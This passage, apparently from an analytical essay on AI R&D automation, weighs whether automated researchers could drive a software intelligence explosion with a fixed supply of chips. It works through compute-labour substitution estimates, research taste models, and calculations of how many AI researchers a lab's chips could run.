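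Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp's algorithmic progress to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp's, with a best guess of about twenty times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make far less progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little more, has to explain the difference.

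One possible explanation is that very large workforces are hard to use well. Greenblatt allows for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while raising AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. If output rises with the 0.7 power of staff numbers in the first case and the 0.3 power in the second, each change alters output by a factor of about three. This discounts the added staff heavily, but the problem could be worse. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI systems take over research and development.

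SlowCorp may also be an unfair comparison. It has 625,000 chips for every researcher and only a week to use them, while current research methods suit companies with far fewer chips per person. A company that had always worked with few people and many chips would have developed different methods, with more automated searches and less hand-tuning. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but the gap would be smaller, so the reversal would imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt concedes part of this, since he expects people to lose more from having a week instead of a year than they would gain from having 50 years.

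A further objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so adding labor alone might help little. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this with wheat farming, where a hundredth of the usual water greatly reduces the harvest but a hundred times the usual water barely increases it. They doubt that AI research works this way, because the field kept advancing while the compute available to researchers grew more than ten-millionfold between 2012, the year of the image-recognition network AlexNet, and 2025. Progress therefore doesn't seem to depend on a narrow balance between the two inputs. They add that companies didn't freely choose today's workforce, since much faster or much better employees can't simply be bought.

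A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown along with compute. The reader suggested that if companies had gained all those chips but had never run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the extra chips might well have stopped helping, because there would have been too few people to plan so many small experiments. On this view, the history of the field provides little evidence about what happens when labour grows and the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't.

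One answer in that discussion was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. It might design its methods for a training run of about 10^25 operations, using a thousandth of the training compute it otherwise could. That would set it back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, by the estimate given there. If its algorithms improved ten times faster as a result, it would make up the loss in about five months. The objector found this plausible but doubted that researchers could have discovered everything important on small models. Tool use, step-by-step reasoning and training on human feedback might have shown no benefit in models as weak as GPT-2.

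Greenblatt and Lifland also question whether today's level of labour is special. They imagine aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers are no better than our median. The aliens could argue that compute would stop a company like NormalCorp from making progress much faster than they do. If they applied the formula with ρ at −0.43 and gave labour and compute equal weight at their own starting point, they would conclude that no workforce could ever be more than about five times as fast as theirs. If NormalCorp is ten times as fast, they would be wrong, and we might be making the same mistake about automated researchers.

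The aliens example shows that a ceiling calculated from the formula depends on how scarce compute is at the starting point, but it doesn't show that compute is plentiful today. If compute has a weight of about two thirds, as companies' spending may indicate, extra labour would help less than the equal-weight figures suggest. But spending is weak evidence of the value of researchers who are faster and better than anyone a company can hire.

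Greenblatt therefore treats the size of AutomatedCorp's initial speed-up as one of the main points of disagreement. He thinks that if the speed-up exceeded twentyfold, AI would probably make at least three years of overall progress within a year, even as ideas became harder to find. He assumes that AI reaches this level before 2032 and that the company goes ahead at full speed.

### Research taste

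Two teams with the same chips can run the same number of experiments and learn very different amounts from them. *Research taste* is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), research taste is the main source of a possible software intelligence explosion. The model, which Lifland and Kokotajlo both work on, comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

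The model first estimates when AI systems could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then follows their research taste until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point they can take over AI research completely. In the last stage, they continue to improve themselves. At each stage, the model calculates research effort as follows:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

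Experiment throughput, the rate at which a company can run experiments, depends on coding labour and experimental compute. The model combines these with the same kind of formula as before. The central estimate of ρ is about −0.155, so the two are mild complements. Faster coding gets experiments started sooner, but past some point only more chips can raise throughput. The project's estimate of that point is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 200 for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour.

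In the model, research effort is throughput multiplied by taste, so better taste can still increase it after the gains from automated coding reach their ceiling. Suppose automated coding has raised throughput fivefold and can raise it no further. In the model, a researcher better than 99.9 percent of colleagues has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. If AI systems raised the company's average taste from the median to that level, research effort would rise from 5 to 18.5 times its original level on the same chips.

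Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much each doubling of software efficiency improves AI research taste and how much harder it makes further progress. For example, if taste improves by 30 percent but further progress becomes 40 percent harder, the next doubling will take about 8 percent longer than the last, and the acceleration will die out. If taste improves by 50 percent instead, the next doubling will come sooner. The project calls the second case a "taste-only singularity" because it requires neither more chips nor better coding.

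With Lifland's median inputs, each successive doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. But the inputs are very uncertain, and in 38 percent of the simulations the doublings speed up. In 17 percent, each doubling takes at most about 70 percent as long as the one before. These calculations leave out any upper limit on intelligence, which would slow the process somewhat.

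The multiplication is the model's most important assumption about compute, and it may be too generous. Researchers develop taste by seeing which experiments work, and what they have learned becomes less useful as the field moves on. If AI systems also need new experiments to keep their taste up to date, a shortage of chips would slow the growth of taste as well as throughput. The estimates also extrapolate far beyond human ability. If taste kept rising at the rate that gives the best human researchers 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, an AI system three times as far above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. Nobody knows whether research ideas can be that much better. The model includes a limit on taste, but the level of that limit is also a guess.

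Lifland expects AI to progress faster than his model predicts once coding is automated. The model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows within a year, and he raises this to 30 percent. He raises the three-year chance from 43 to 60 percent. One of his reasons is that the model leaves out a shift towards research that needs less compute, which is Davidson's argument. Another is that AI might speed up the design and production of chips. These probabilities don't describe progress on fixed computing power, because the model already includes growth in compute and Lifland's adjustments allow for faster chip production.

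The earlier *AI 2027* model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experimental compute moved the expected arrival of a superhuman coder back by about a year. The new model still doesn't model training data separately and assumes that gains from data keep pace with gains from algorithms. Lifland thinks a shortage of data could delay progress somewhat. Forethought argues that software progress already means getting the same capabilities from less data as well as less compute, so an explosion wouldn't need data to grow ever faster.

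In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two kinds of evidence to the model: AI revenue figures and estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. This evidence mainly helps estimate how close AI is to automating coding. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that he expected little new evidence within a year about how fast AI would improve once coding was automated.

### The Davidson and Houlden simulation

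In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate progress from the point when AI systems can do all AI research, with the stock of chips held fixed. The outcome depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start, the returns to research effort (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. None of these is well known, so they ran the simulation with many combinations of values.

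They found it likely that AI would progress more than three times as fast as usual for a year. They thought more than ten times was possible, but didn't expect thirty times without a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different way of building AI. These results are far more moderate than an unlimited explosion, though the middle case would still fit ten years of progress into one.

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden measure progress in the simulation by starting from the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, then raising their estimate to allow for models that become more capable at the same cost. They convert all gains into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers this a less natural measure than research taste, because it expects an explosion in AI progress to come mainly from better choices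 of experiment.

Measuring research input by the number of researchers also makes it easy to underestimate the role of chips. Because the simulation holds compute fixed, a shortage of it can appear only as a smaller initial speed-up or a lower r. The reduction could be large. At σ = 1, with a compute weight of two thirds, research effort grows as the cube root of labour, so eight times as many researchers would only double it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that such a weight cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Progress would still speed up when AI systems first took over, but each further improvement would then take longer than the last.

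Fixed chips also make the simulation cautious in one respect, because a real company would probably keep adding chips while its automated researchers worked.

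## How many automated researchers the chips could run

A company's chips limit how many automated researchers it can run at once. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. We can roughly estimate the number of automated researchers by dividing the number of tokens the chips can generate in a day by the number that a day of research takes.

### From tokens to researchers

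Chan and colleagues do this calculation for OpenAI. They estimate that its chips for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens:

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The chips could run an estimated 20 million automated researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of human ones. The estimate of how many tokens a day's research takes could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

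The figure of 500,000 tokens comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used to compare models with human experts. The models produced that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. This measures how much they wrote in a working day, but they might need far more tokens to match a good researcher's daily work. RE-Bench also dates from 2024, and newer models reason at much greater length.

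Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 essay that estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first starts from OpenAI's chips, which had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. OpenAI used 44 percent of that power to run models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second starts from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

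It is harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. The table shows how much the answer matters.

| Measure of a human working day | Tokens per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought, at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Models' output in RE-Bench runs | 500,000 | 20 million |
| GPT-5's output on software tasks that take people an hour, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
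| Operations in a human brain, at 10^15 a second | not used | about 100,000 |

The RE-Bench row is based on 10 trillion tokens a day, and the other token-based rows are based on 19 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI counted only work that models could already do, so the estimate does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

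### How far the number could move

Both estimates assume that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. Suppose it needed ten times as much per token, because the model was larger, and a hundred times as many tokens, because it had to think longer or try more approaches. Each automated researcher would then use a thousand times as much computing power, and the chips could run 20,000 of them rather than 20 million. That would still be twice the number of people, in all roles, who worked at the leading AI developers in 2025, which Epoch AI put at roughly 10,000.

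OpenAI's use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, suggests that 20 million is too high for the way people now work with them. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5, 500,000 tokens cost $5. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices customers pay. The organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. If that ratio also held for the median researcher, a day of agent work cost about $200, which is 40 times the $5 estimate. At that cost, the same capacity would support about 500,000 agents. The comparison is crude because the $600 includes charges for text that the models read, and users at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000.

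Other changes raise the number. The chips on the market have improved faster at running agents than at raw calculation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. If OpenAI's capacity had also grown 4.6-fold, it could have run 92 million automated researchers instead of 20 million.

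Better software also lets a company generate more tokens on the chips it already owns. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the code that performs the model's calculations on the chips. That and related work cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent, so the same budget could serve a quarter more users. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a small "draft" model, which predicts several tokens ahead so that the large model can check them together. This made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. These are the company's own figures, but they show one way automated researchers could increase the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run.

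Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many equally able automated researchers in under two years. But part of the fall comes from better hardware, which wouldn't help a company whose stock of chips stayed the same. An estimate that excludes hardware improvements is about 3.2-fold a year, at which rate a hundredfold increase in researchers would take about four years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

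### Agents already running

The Reuters journalist Aditya Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If that number held around the clock, the agents worked the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. At 500,000 tokens a shift, they would need 45 billion tokens a day, less than half a percent of the capacity that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI. If each shift used a thousand times as much computing power, as in the low estimate above, they would need more than four times that capacity. So today's agents almost certainly use far less computing power than the low estimate assumes. But people still direct them, and a system that could do the whole job might need more.

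A running agent may also spend much of its time waiting for a program or experiment to finish. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, they averaged about 45 an hour each. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens they use, and a worse one to how many researchers they could replace.

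OpenAI's use of research agents has grown very fast. Until June 2026, the agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

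OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had risen 100-fold, which fits this pattern. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, which would leave almost all the research chips for other work, or from 0.3 percent to 30 percent, which would make agents one of the chips' main uses.

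### Competition for the same chips

The estimate of 20 million assumes that all the chips OpenAI uses to run models go to research. If OpenAI kept 90 percent of them for customers, the estimate would fall to 2 million. A company could turn customers away for a while, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for its next chips. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

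A company may not control all the chips that run its models, either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to move the computing power used there to research.

Within research, automated researchers compete for chips with experiments and final training runs, so each one reduces the number of experiments a company can run. Chips can move between research projects quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent. An increase in the same type of training on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop.

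A company could also rent chips from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the rest could run automated researchers at the same rate, 20 million at OpenAI would correspond to roughly 130 to 200 million worldwide. A developer with very productive automated researchers might outbid other users for chips, so its supply could grow for a time even if factories made no more.

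### The best division of research chips

The formula for research effort shows how a company should divide its chips between thinking and testing. Suppose AI systems do all the research labour. The company has C research chips and uses a share s of them to run automated researchers, with n researchers on each chip. The remaining chips run experiments. When σ is 1, research effort is:

F = ((1 − s)C)^γ × (nsC)^(1 − γ)

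Moving a few more chips to researchers adds labour and takes away experiments. Effort is highest when the proportional gain from one equals the proportional loss from the other:

(1 − γ)/s = γ/(1 − s), so s = 1 − γ

If compute has a weight of two thirds, the company should use a third of its research chips to run automated researchers and two thirds for experiments. A moderate mistake in this split would reduce effort only a little. With 10 percent of the chips running researchers, effort would be about 18 percent below its maximum, but with 1 percent it would be about 60 percent below.

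The number of researchers per chip, n, has dropped out of the answer, so cheaper researchers don't change the best division. That is true only when σ is exactly 1. For other values the best division satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = ((1 − γ)/γ)^σ × n^(σ − 1)

The table gives the best share for automated researchers with equal weights, in units that make n equal to 1 at the start.

| σ | At the start | When each chip runs 10 times as many | When each chip runs 100 times as many |
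|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If researchers and experiments are complements, a company that can suddenly run far more researchers per chip soon has more ideas than it can test, so it does best to move chips from researchers to experiments. If they are substitutes, it does best to move chips the other way and replace tests with thinking, which now takes less compute. Even in the top row, where the researchers' share of chips falls from 50 to 9 percent, their number rises 18-fold because each chip runs a hundred times as many.

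The 100-fold rise at OpenAI does not show that the two are substitutes. Spending on agents would have risen steeply whether σ was 0.5 or 2, because OpenAI started from almost nothing at a time when agents were becoming able to do work that only people had done before. The table, by contrast, describes a company whose AI systems already do all the research labour.

The share of research compute also leaves out human labour, which agents were replacing. Suppose a hypothetical company spends $1 billion a year on researchers' salaries and $2 billion on experiments. If its spending on agents rises 100-fold, from $2 million to $200 million, human and agent labour together go from 33 to 38 percent of the total. To learn about σ, outsiders would need to track spending on salaries, agents and experiments together, preferably after agents had stopped taking on new kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues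 ask AI companies to publish this breakdown of their research spending.

### Experiments per researcher

Far more researchers would have to share the chips that run experiments. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used about half of them for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If 3,000 human researchers shared those 850,000 chips equally, each would have about 283. If 20 million researchers shared them, they would have one chip for every 24 researchers, or about an hour of chip time each per day.

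By Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5, a test using a thousandth of the final training run's computing power would take a single H100 between 3,600 and 16,500 days. The table shows how long one such test would take a researcher with an equal share of the chips.

| Researchers | H100s each | Time to pay for one small test |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 283 | 13 to 58 days |
| 20,000 | 42 | 3 to 13 months |
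| 2 million | 0.4 | 23 to 106 years |
| 20 million | 0.04 | 230 to 1,060 years |

No company would divide its chips this way. Large teams would plan each test together, and the 850,000 chips could run about 50 to 240 tests a day. With 20 million researchers, that is at least 85,000 days of thinking per test. Some of that thinking would go into much smaller tests, or into software improvements that need hardly any testing. How much the rest could add depends on how far labour can replace research compute.

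The table also shows that the less compute each automated researcher needs to run, the less each has for experiments, so having more compute per researcher partly makes up for a low headcount. If each needed a thousand times as much compute to run as Chan and colleagues assume, there would be only 20,000 of them, but each would have about a seventh of the experimental compute that a human has in this example.

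Human researchers who use agents are already running more experiments. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot, so we can't tell from the record how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expects that compute may become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink.

### More copies, faster copies or better ones

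The same number of tokens can support many researchers at human speed or fewer that think faster. For instance, 20 million researchers working at human speed produce as many tokens as 400,000 working 50 times as fast. AutomatedCorp, the imaginary company with 200,000 very fast researchers, would need as many tokens as 10 million researchers working at human speed.

Speed helps when each step of a project depends on the one before. A single fast researcher can finish a long argument or debug a complicated program in an hour, while fifty slow ones might get in each other's way. Faster copies also avoid some of the limits on how much work a company can usefully do in parallel. But chips generate the most tokens when they handle many requests together. To answer each copy sooner, a company has to handle fewer requests at a time and accept fewer tokens in total. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten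 a training run that takes three months.

Estimates of how fast a company's staff would have to work to double AI progress vary widely, and none of the three here is based on an experiment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast as now. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eight times, and an estimate it quotes from Anthropic as meaning about 40 times.

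A company can also use its chips to run a more capable model. If the better model needs twice as much computing power per researcher-day, the company can run half as many copies. Progress may slow by less than half, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, it would slow by only 29 percent, so a moderately better model could make up for the smaller workforce.

Some problems may also need a level of skill that no number of weaker researchers can supply. Standard growth models measure research labour as a single quantity, in which enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

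### A model of efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. It holds fixed the number of human researchers and the chips for running AI systems. *Capability*, written α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much useful work a chip does on those tasks. Better algorithms improve both, but further improvements become harder to find.

The tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. Here σ measures how readily one research task can replace another, rather than how readily labour can replace experiments. If human labour is L, unlimited copies of the AI could raise research output to at most:

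R_max = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, the model's central value, AI that could do half the tasks would raise output at most sixfold, however many copies ran. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. But reaching these limits takes many copies. Output also can't exceed the sum of human and AI labour, so if the chips supply ten times as much labour as the human staff, output can be at most 11 times what people achieve alone, even if AI could do nearly everything.

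A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here λ and β mean the same as in the equation for algorithmic progress. The exponent η sets how fast efficiency rises as algorithms improve, and μ sets how fast the human-only share of tasks shrinks. Gains in efficiency can't make up for slow gains in capability, or the reverse. If efficiency rises too slowly, the company runs short of AI labour, and if capability rises too slowly, more and more copies wait for people to do the remaining tasks.

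Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. Efficiency on a fixed task rose about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading developers grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold.

For capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long the software and research tasks that models complete with 50 percent success take people. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold. The result depends on the assumptions that METR's 96 tasks resemble the work of AI research and that length is what makes a task hard for AI. A short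 decision about which project to drop, for example, may be harder to automate than a long programming task.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs, which is a firmer result. Its growth rate is also the most uncertain input, with the estimates he combines ranging from about 9 percent a year to 3.2-fold a year. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

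In the model, AI never automates research completely, and an AI system that is better than any human at a task counts only as a cheaper way of doing it. The model therefore can't represent the explosion driven by superhuman research taste that the AI Futures Project describes. A larger problem for a company with a fixed supply of chips is that the model's AI researchers never have to give up chips to test their ideas. The efficiency gains behind the figure of 1.07 also came from years in which developers were rapidly adding chips for experiments, but the calculation attributes those gains entirely to labour. If experiments produced even a modest part of the gains, the efficiency returns fall below 1.

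## How far labour can replace research compute

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ inside AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got two conflicting results from the same data. In one, labour can replace research compute very easily, so millions of automated researchers could achieve a great deal with a fixed stock of chips. In the other, labour can hardly replace research compute at all.

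### Reading σ from prices

Suppose researchers' wages rise while computing power gets cheaper. If a company can do the same research with fewer people and more chips, it will buy many more chips per employee. Otherwise, it will keep nearly the same mix and pay the higher wages. We can therefore infer σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the size of the shift, as long as companies choose the cheapest mix that gives them the research effort they want.

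At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on chips. With the standard formula for research effort, that condition becomes:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

As before, K is research compute and L is research staff. The average wage is w, and the price of an operation is p. Whitfill and Wu fitted a straight line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated σ from the slope. They gave each company its own constant so that differences in how good the companies were at research wouldn't distort the result. They also assumed that AI systems did no research labour before 2025.

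The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When wages rose by 10 percent relative to the price of computing, compute per employee rose by about 28 percent, whereas machinery per worker rose by about 7 percent in the factory studies. If σ is 2.58 and the weights are equal, a hundredfold rise in labour would raise research effort about 35-fold, and adding more labour could keep raising it without limit.

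The second model counts near-frontier experiments instead of operations. If T is a company's training compute for the year, the number of experiments it can run is:

E = x × K/T

Here x reflects how far researchers can shrink a test and still learn what they need. If runs a thousandth the size of the final one are informative enough, x is 1,000. The regression for this model includes training compute as a second explanatory variable and estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

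### Why the same spending gives opposite answers

This could happen, for example, if wages and staff numbers stayed the same, the price of a computing operation halved, and a company quadrupled the compute for both its final training run and its research.

| | Counting operations | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Halves | Doubles |
| Units used per employee | Quadruple | Stay the same |
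| Spending on research compute | Doubles | Doubles |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

The company's spending is the same in both columns. An operation costs half as much as before, but a near-frontier experiment needs four times as many operations, so the experiment costs twice as much. In the left column, the company spends more on operations even though they got cheaper, which suggests that it was replacing labour with compute. In the right column, it spends more on experiments that got more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

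The choice between the models therefore depends on whether useful tests have to grow with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first model. But they point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the slope, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is a good reason to doubt the first model, but it gives little support to the second, because adding a variable to a wrong model can produce another wrong model.

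The method gives no reason to expect that the true value of σ lies between the two estimates. Suppose the size of a useful test grows with the square root of the size of the training run. In the example, each test then needs twice as many operations at half the price, so its cost stays the same. The company still runs twice as many tests per employee, but since relative prices haven't changed, no value of σ can explain the increase. Something else must have caused it, such as investors becoming more willing to pay for compute. The same cause could have affected both published estimates.

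The second model also removes one way better algorithms could help. Suppose a company has enough research compute for 40 tests, each a hundredth the size of its final training run, and its algorithms then become twice as efficient. If it uses the gain to train a better model with the same compute, a test a hundredth the size of that run needs as much compute as before, so the company can still run only 40. In the formula, the gain multiplies both K and T and cancels out.

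The company could run 80 tests if it halved its final training run and settled for a model as capable as the old one. Automated researchers might also raise x by learning to predict large-scale results from smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they think more research could plausibly improve such predictions.

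Later papers interpret these results differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) mentions only the finding that labour and frontier experiments are complements. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but say nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive.

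### Weaknesses in the data

The figures for research compute are the weakest, since Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute throughout. If the true ratio was different but constant, the slope would be unaffected, but if the ratio changed, both results could be overturned. If research compute in the example had doubled rather than quadrupled, the company's spending on it would have stayed level with salaries, and both models would have given a σ of 1.

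The assumption is a particular problem for the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes (unless x does), so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation. The regression really measures whether staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices after accounting for training compute, and they barely did.

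The estimated levels of research compute look wrong too. The training figures come from a database of notable models, which omits much of what companies train. For OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, the method implies research compute costing roughly $30 million, while press reports put the cost at $1 billion for 2024. The slope would be unaffected if the estimates were too low by the same factor every year, but it's hard to be confident of that when the gap is so large.

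The headcounts include sales and administrative staff, so if those groups grew faster than research staff, the figures understate the rise in compute per researcher. The wage data are good for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, because financial statements for those years give total spending on staff. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu relied on sources such as job adverts and salary websites, and assumed that salary made up 40 percent of total pay.

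They repeated the analysis in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Observations | σ, counting operations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
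| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The split between the two models also appears in the row for DeepMind, the company with the best wage data, which suggests that guesswork about wages didn't cause it. But the estimate in the first column is less stable than the main result suggests. From 2020 onwards, it is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but with different compute prices the estimate falls to 0.89, which is below the most important threshold, 1, and would make labour and compute complements instead of substitutes.

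They don't explain in their table how they changed the prices. One reason to change them is that better algorithms make each operation more useful, so the price of useful computing falls faster than the price of chips. A full correction must also raise the quantity of computing by the same factor. If algorithms in the example became twice as efficient, correcting only the price would cut σ from 2 to 1, while correcting both would cut it to 1.5. The full correction moves an estimate towards 1 but never past it, so an estimate that crosses 1 needs some other explanation.

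More seriously, compute per employee and the relative price of labour both rose over most of the period, and a straight line will fit almost any two things that rise together. The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute and labour as they wanted at the market price, but chips can be scarce, large buyers may get discounts, and a company can't double its research staff quickly without hiring weaker researchers. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for their uncertainty about the underlying figures, the standard error of the main estimate rose from 0.34 to 0.66, and even the larger figure doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

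Like the factory studies, even perfect data of this kind would show only the effect of adding ordinary human staff.

### Other ways to model research

Davidson points out that better algorithms let the same chips run more tests on models of a given capability, as well as more automated researchers. The standard formula leaves out the extra tests because it counts raw operations. If algorithms became twice as efficient, a company with 1,000 automated researchers and 100 tests a month could run 2,000 researchers and 200 tests. Research effort would double whether σ was 0.5 or 2, because the ratio of researchers to tests would stay the same.

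In this version, a low σ still limits the first jump, when automation multiplies labour but not tests. It matters much less afterwards, provided that training and running models become more efficient at about the same rate. If running them improved faster, researchers would again outnumber tests, and if the two are complements, the slower improvement would determine the rate of progress. The argument also fails if only near-frontier experiments count, unless the company stops increasing the capability of the models it trains.

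Another approach starts from the growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues also use as their starting point. In its basic form, progress depends on research labour and on the ideas that people have already found. A version for AI research can add compute and let better algorithms improve both inputs:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (A^a × K)^m × (A^d × L)^n

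The exponents m and n set how strongly progress responds to compute and labour, respectively. When algorithms improve, a sets how much further the available compute goes, and d sets how much more effective researchers become. In most fields d is close to zero, since a better variety of wheat, for example, doesn't make plant breeders more effective. In automated AI research d could be large, but nobody has measured it.

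This model is useful for thinking about how ideas build up over time, but it assumes how well labour can substitute for compute. It multiplies compute by labour, which sets σ to 1, so there is no ceiling: a tenfold rise in labour always speeds up progress by the same factor, however few chips there are. A modeller can avoid this by putting the standard formula inside the growth equation, as Whitfill and Wu did, but must still choose a value for σ.

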